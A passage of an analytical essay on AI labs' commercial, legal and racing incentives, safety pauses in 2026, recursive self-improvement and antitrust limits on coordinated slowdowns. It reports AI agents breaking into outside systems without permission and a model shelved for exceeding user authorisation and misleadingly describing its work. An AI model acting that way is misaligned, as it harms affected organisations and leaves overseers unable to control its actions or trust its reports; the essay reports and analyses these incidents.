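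Anthropic had refused a similar partnership, and Claude gained from the comparison. Its US downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Subscription revenue through the app rose by about 60% over those days, which suggests that some people were doing more than making a gesture. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

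These percentages describe changes in the small numbers of users who join or leave each day. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand normally deleted the app each day, four days at three times that rate would remove an extra 0.8% of users. Lee puts ChatGPT's daily American users at only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide user count rose on the Monday. Claude had already climbed about 100 places in Apple's rankings in the weeks before 22 February, and Anthropic had recently made it easier to import memories from other chatbots.

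People were also objecting to who OpenAI worked with, not to the results of its safety tests, so the episode is poor evidence that users would notice a lab cutting its testing from two months to two weeks. It does suggest that some customers will act over possible harm to other people when the issue is simple and in the news. But ChatGPT's total number of users kept growing despite the protest.

### The pauses of 2026

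In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and paused training of its most capable models again in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

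Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also delayed the initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month, but said it did so to guard against theft of the model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A thief would get the product Anthropic sells without paying for the training, so commercial self-interest could explain this delay.

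At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them about the work it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. These faults could endanger outsiders, but they also make an agent harder to sell. A company that asks an agent to correct one spreadsheet doesn't want it to change another and then give a misleading account of its work.

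The financial results since July are mixed:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth | 18% in the second quarter | Nearly 50% in the third | Lower prices and the release of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth | 145% in the second quarter | 45% in the third | Weaker models and stronger rivals |
| OpenAI's valuation in its planned funding round | About $1.4 trillion in September | $1.25 trillion in November | A postponed stock market listing |
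| Anthropic's valuation | $2 trillion in mid-August | About $1.5 trillion in October | Slower growth and cheaper alternatives |

OpenAI's growth accelerated in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so any sales it lost over the attack were smaller than those it gained for other reasons. Anthropic's growth slowed, and besides the weaker models mentioned earlier, thezvi points to data retention problems with its Fable models. Those problems are a kind of safety concern, but one about customers' own data.

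Anthropic's valuation is weak evidence that investors punished the company for the breaches. It was $2 trillion about two weeks after Anthropic disclosed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and fell later as growth slowed. Customers of the developer platform Vercel still gave Anthropic nearly two-thirds of their spending in August.

These figures don't show what would have happened without the incidents. OpenAI might have grown by 60% instead of 50%, or large customers might leave only when their contracts end. A lab's reputation for safety can win it business only if its competitors have worse ones, and customers who wanted to avoid both labs had few better choices because Google and Meta had similar failures.

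Training pauses also have a delayed effect on sales. Customers could keep using the models OpenAI had already released. OpenAI would lose sales later if a rival released a better model before OpenAI's next one was ready.

Rivals kept releasing models between the launches of GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed OpenAI's model on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis' overall index and had a lower launch price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on that index, ahead of Google's 60 but behind Anthropic's 65. These launches don't prove that anyone hurried to exploit OpenAI's delay, because the rivals may have planned them long before.

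OpenAI returned with a better, cheaper product. It charged 20% less per token than for the previous Astra, and Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. OpenAI advertises professional work, coding and efficiency in its summary of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The full announcement has a section on safety, but OpenAI evidently didn't think safety was what would mainly attract buyers.

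### Customers, courts and politicians

OpenAI had legal and political reasons, as well as commercial ones, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its agents had entered US government websites and an Australian health database without permission. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the same week that OpenAI shelved the model. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes.

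Commercial, legal and political pressures sometimes encourage the same precaution. Keeping an agent within its instructions pleases customers, reduces the risk of being sued and reassures politicians. Preventing criminals from misusing a model also reduces legal risk and reassures politicians, but it may annoy customers. If a lab paused only to prevent such misuse, when it was not under investigation and its users did not benefit, that would be better evidence that it cared about safety for its own sake.

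Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for developing dangerous models, is harder to attribute to a demand for safety. Anthropic had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February no longer committed it to pausing when it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

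Claude's downloads roughly doubled later that week because people approved of Anthropic's refusal to work with the Department of War. Most of the new users had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some may have known about the change and still preferred Anthropic to OpenAI. Either way, weakening the promise didn't prevent a surge of customers who chose Claude partly on moral grounds.

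Anthropic's argument also implies that it didn't expect customers to make up for what it would lose by pausing alone. Hindustan Times reports that the company warned investors in October that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

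Anthropic delayed training later in the year, so it was still willing to pause even without the old promise. But the promise would have helped customers hold it to account. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works only if buyers can tell when a company has broken its word, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether Anthropic had a significant lead on the day it decided not to pause.

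## When competition for customers becomes a race again

If the leading company's best model helped it build the next one faster, its lead could grow by itself and would then be worth far more. In that case, the frequent changes of leader in 2025 and 2026 would be the opening stage of a race to one prize.

This can matter to a lab even if the lab thinks it's unlikely. The hypothetical lab from the beginning earned $1 billion from a two-month lead, while permanently winning the whole market would have brought it an extra $3.5 billion every month. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that income is worth $420 billion today. If two months of extra progress raised the lab's chance of winning it by one percentage point, that progress would be worth another $4.2 billion, about four times what the lead earns from customers.

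This prize depends on having the best model inside the lab, whether or not customers can buy it. A lab might keep that model to itself so that rivals can't learn from its answers. Testing before release would then do little good, because the danger would come from training the model and using it for research.

### When a lead grows

Whether a lead grows depends on how much the leader gains from its better models and how quickly rivals catch up by copying or outspending it. In a simple version,

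monthly change in the lead = (a − m) × lead − s

Here *a* is the extra progress the leader makes each month for every point it is ahead. Rivals erase a fraction *m* of the lead each month by imitation, for instance by hiring the leader's staff or training on its model's answers. They gain another *s* points by spending more on research than the leader does.

The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 1.2 points a month. If each point of lead makes research 9% more productive, and progress rises in proportion, *a* is about 0.105. If *m* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.1, a one-point lead shrinks, but a three-point lead grows. The threshold is 1.8 points, or about seven weeks of progress. In this example, labs could overtake each other for years, until one of them happened to get two points ahead.

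If rivals could instead erase more than 10.5% of the lead every month, no lead would grow, however large. Rivals seem to have kept up so far through imitation and spending, since the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. But that comparison covers only released models.

### How strong the feedback is

The 9% comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Its main models leave out rival firms, so they address whether AI progress speeds up, not which firm wins. All firms could speed up together without any of them getting further ahead.

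They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding researchers and chips. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, the better model helps with research, and the research produces better algorithms. To keep accelerating, this loop has to satisfy

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

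They take the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number, which measures how much efficiency raises a model's score, is about 6.5, so a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points.

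At 9%, a one-point improvement eventually leads to about another 0.6 points, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The feedback fades, and the total is about 2.5 points. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point.

The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because engineers were judging their own productivity. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, so the current figure may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Both numbers suggest that research effort per point of capability is rising, though neither measures it directly.

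Other parts of research could slow the loop. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one step but couldn't improve the other, training would become only twice as efficient. Experiments also need chips, however many ideas a lab has. Anthropic has already hit a similar limit because its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic still thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, and that it thinks it is on a path where AI makes companies much more productive while people keep control of the direction.

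AI may also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work customers pay for. A lab could then build a large research lead that didn't show in its market share, so market data would be a poor way to tell that a race to one prize had begun.

Revenue from customers can strengthen the feedback too, because a better model earns more money to pay for chips to train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but not in their 15% threshold, and they note that investors still fund much of the labs' spending. Market share may therefore help a lab's research mostly by attracting investment.

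### A prize that depends on arrival dates

Gan's model combines a commercial prize with a catastrophe that would hit every lab. It covers the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety always gets 5%, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research.

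A catastrophe at one lab destroys all three businesses. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize. If lab *n* finishes in month *Tₙ*, its chance of winning the prize is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

The contest sensitivity, *κ*, measures how much a head start counts towards lasting leadership, so it combines share sensitivity with lead persistence. In the main example it is 0.075 a month, which gives a lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals a 55% chance of the prize. As in the earlier lottery, risk-neutral labs would behave the same way if they divided the prize in proportion to their chances of winning it.

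The winner's prize is half of the industry's final value, and the three labs split the other half equally. The winner therefore ends up with two-thirds of the total and each of the other two labs with a sixth. Every lab survives in this winner-take-most market, yet they all race very hard.

To see why, consider a lab deciding whether to take one month longer. Delay helps because safety research has more time to make later models less dangerous. But the lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks in each month, by at least

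r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* the number of labs and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value.

- The first term, 0.25%, is the cost of receiving the money a month later.
- The second, 0.5%, is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy three businesses, but each lab counts only the loss of its own.
- The last term, 7.5%, is the contest part. A lab that delays gives its rivals a better chance of the prize.

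Together they come to about 8.3%. If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab loses ground to a rival, and the labs count all three losses. A month's delay is then worthwhile even if it lowers the hazard by only 0.25%.

| Three labs | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, *κ* half as large | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
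| Racing, *κ* twice as large | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Separate choices, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even 0.06% of the lab's computing power at month 69 is more than its entire stock at the start, because computing power doubles every six months in the model and has grown almost 2,900-fold by then.

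Halving the prize has about the same effect as halving *κ*, because the contest part depends on their product. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the winner gets 50% of the total and each of the others gets 25%. Racing labs then use 8% of their computing for capability research, and the risk falls to 49%. If the prize is three-quarters of the value, the winner gets 83% and the risk rises to 81%. In this model, a market that leaves the losers with healthy businesses is much safer than one that doesn't, but can still be very dangerous.

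The contest and the hazard externality also make each other worse. Removing the contest alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and removing the externality alone lowers it to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first.

### What the numbers can't tell us

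Gan assumes the 75% and the 18 months, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs would use half of their computing for capability research, and sets *κ* to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, not whether real labs do.

If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25% instead, the result under a common rule is 3.8%. The contest then explains 44% of the difference, averaged over the two orders of removal, down from 65%. If safety research didn't make later models less dangerous, delay would only prolong the exposure, and labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

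The model also leaves out what customers pay during takeoff, so labs that follow the common rule earn nothing from the almost 95% of their computing that they give to customers. That income would give real labs a reason to spend less on research, though they would also have a reason to spend more, because they would lose customers to better models. In the race game of Han and colleagues, a good income from the market made a distant prize less important. The same could happen here, but nobody has calculated the result.

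### Stopping while both firms still earn money

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms with no finish line. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, so a firm that stops can keep selling what it has built but loses business if its rival continues. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing.

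In one version the firms divide customers with the same kind of formula as in Emery and colleagues' race. Better technology also makes the market more valuable, at a rate *b*. If *g* is share sensitivity, a small step forward by one of two equal firms raises its profit at a rate of *b + g/2*. The *g* is halved because the firm already has half of the customers. A firm prefers to stop once the risk of disaster is larger than this gain. If the risk starts at *h* and grows at a rate *k*, that happens at time

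T = (1/k) × ln((b + g/2) / h)

With *b* at 0.3, *h* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.4, the limit is 1.0 if *g* is 0, 3.5 if *g* is 1 and 4.7 if *g* is 2. The firms can therefore go further into danger when customers respond more strongly to small leads, even though both survive and neither is trying to win a final prize.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. This reasoning fails if there is a delay, because the rival keeps advancing and taking customers until it notices, and the danger continues in the meantime.

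Another of the paper's examples shows how much the delay can matter. The risk is already high enough that both firms would like to stop, and a disaster would happen after one period on average if they continued. The values below are in multiples of a firm's current profit per period:

| What the firms do | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| One stops, and its rival notices after 10 periods on average | 1.38 for the firm that stops |
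| Neither ever stops | 1.18 |
| One stops, and its rival notices after 20 periods on average | 1.07 for the firm that stops |

With the longer delay, a firm that expects its rival to continue does better by continuing too, although both would be far richer if both stopped. This happens only when the delay is very long, about 15 periods when a disaster takes only one. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they go past the limit while waiting for each other.

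Distrust can do more damage than slow news. Suppose news takes two periods on average, and each firm thinks its rival may be unwilling ever to stop. If each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, both firms continue until disaster. Above about 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile even if the rival waits for confirmation. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together or continue forever, depending on what each expects the other to do.

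Faster news doesn't always help. If the average delay drops to 1.25 periods, the 17% falls to about 13%, because a willing rival responds sooner. But the 9% rises to about 11%, because a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other has stopped.

Real labs can pause and start again, as they did in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In the paper, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is danger only when the most advanced AI model is ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, wait for safety research to catch up if it is high, and may do either in between. The threat of a future race can keep both firms waiting.

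Suppose firms raise their profits by 4% a year when they all advance at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast as they do. By the paper's formula, the firms jointly prefer to keep pace with safety research only if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 2% a year. Most of the public would probably want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but the firms in the model consider only their own lost profits.

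Labs find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they hide their models, because one lab can build a larger lead before its rivals can respond. The same secrecy protects a research lead from imitation.

### One lab's restraint, a common limit and shared findings

According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and wants a verifiable way for labs in several countries to slow down together. Gan's model partly supports this argument. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. By the model's formula, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

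One lab's restraint can achieve more in *Racing to Ruin* than in Gan's model, where labs choose once and can't respond to what happens later. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival that sees the restraint may stop too. Restraint that rivals can check is therefore more useful than a promise, as long as those rivals would rather stop than win.

Gan's common limit has to restrict capability research itself. If a rule only required every lab to devote 25% of its computing to safety, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, and the risk would fall to 53.6%. With the same share of computing devoted to safety, a common limit on capability research would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

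Publishing every capability finding immediately, as in the earlier open-source case, would slow Gan's labs as much as a common limit would. They would lose nothing by publishing, because they have no customers, but a real lab would be giving its rivals much of what it sells.

### Arms control or a cartel

A common limit is harder to arrange when the labs are also sellers. Suppose two labs agree to halve their spending on new models. If they are racing towards a catastrophe, this is like an arms control treaty. In an ordinary market, an agreement with the same wording would make both labs richer while customers waited longer for better products.

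In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect existing companies. That danger is greater if AI companies are competing in an ordinary market today, because customers then benefit a lot from new entrants and cheap open-weight models.

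American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. According to Department of Justice guidance that Gan cites, this more lenient test applies to qualifying research ventures and to work on common standards. An agreement to use common tests for models would probably be easier to defend than one that set release dates or limited research.

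Labs can't justify an agreement to limit competition simply by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Companies have faced antitrust cases before over agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over cleaner diesel exhaust. An agreement between AI labs to slow down would hold back the source of the danger rather than a safety improvement. But European law specifically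 covers agreements that limit "technical development", and allows them only under strict conditions, including that consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids the hardest of these questions because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary and has no penalties. In Gan's model, it wouldn't slow the race because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up, though the audits could make each lab safer. A law firm that Gan cites says even this modest accord may raise antitrust concerns because the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set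 standards.

A law that limited every lab would be legally safer for them than a private pact. Companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other, and American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a law. The government would still have to catch cheating, since a lab that secretly sped up would gain a head start over the others. If labs checked each other's research plans, they would learn the kind of information that helps a cartel. An independent inspector could instead tell the labs only whether each one was within the limit.

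An American law would not bind foreign labs. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on average, so a long American delay could let them catch up. In Gan's model, the common rule lowers the risk to 6% by delaying the end of takeoff by more than four years. If the delay can't exceed one year, the risk is still 47%.
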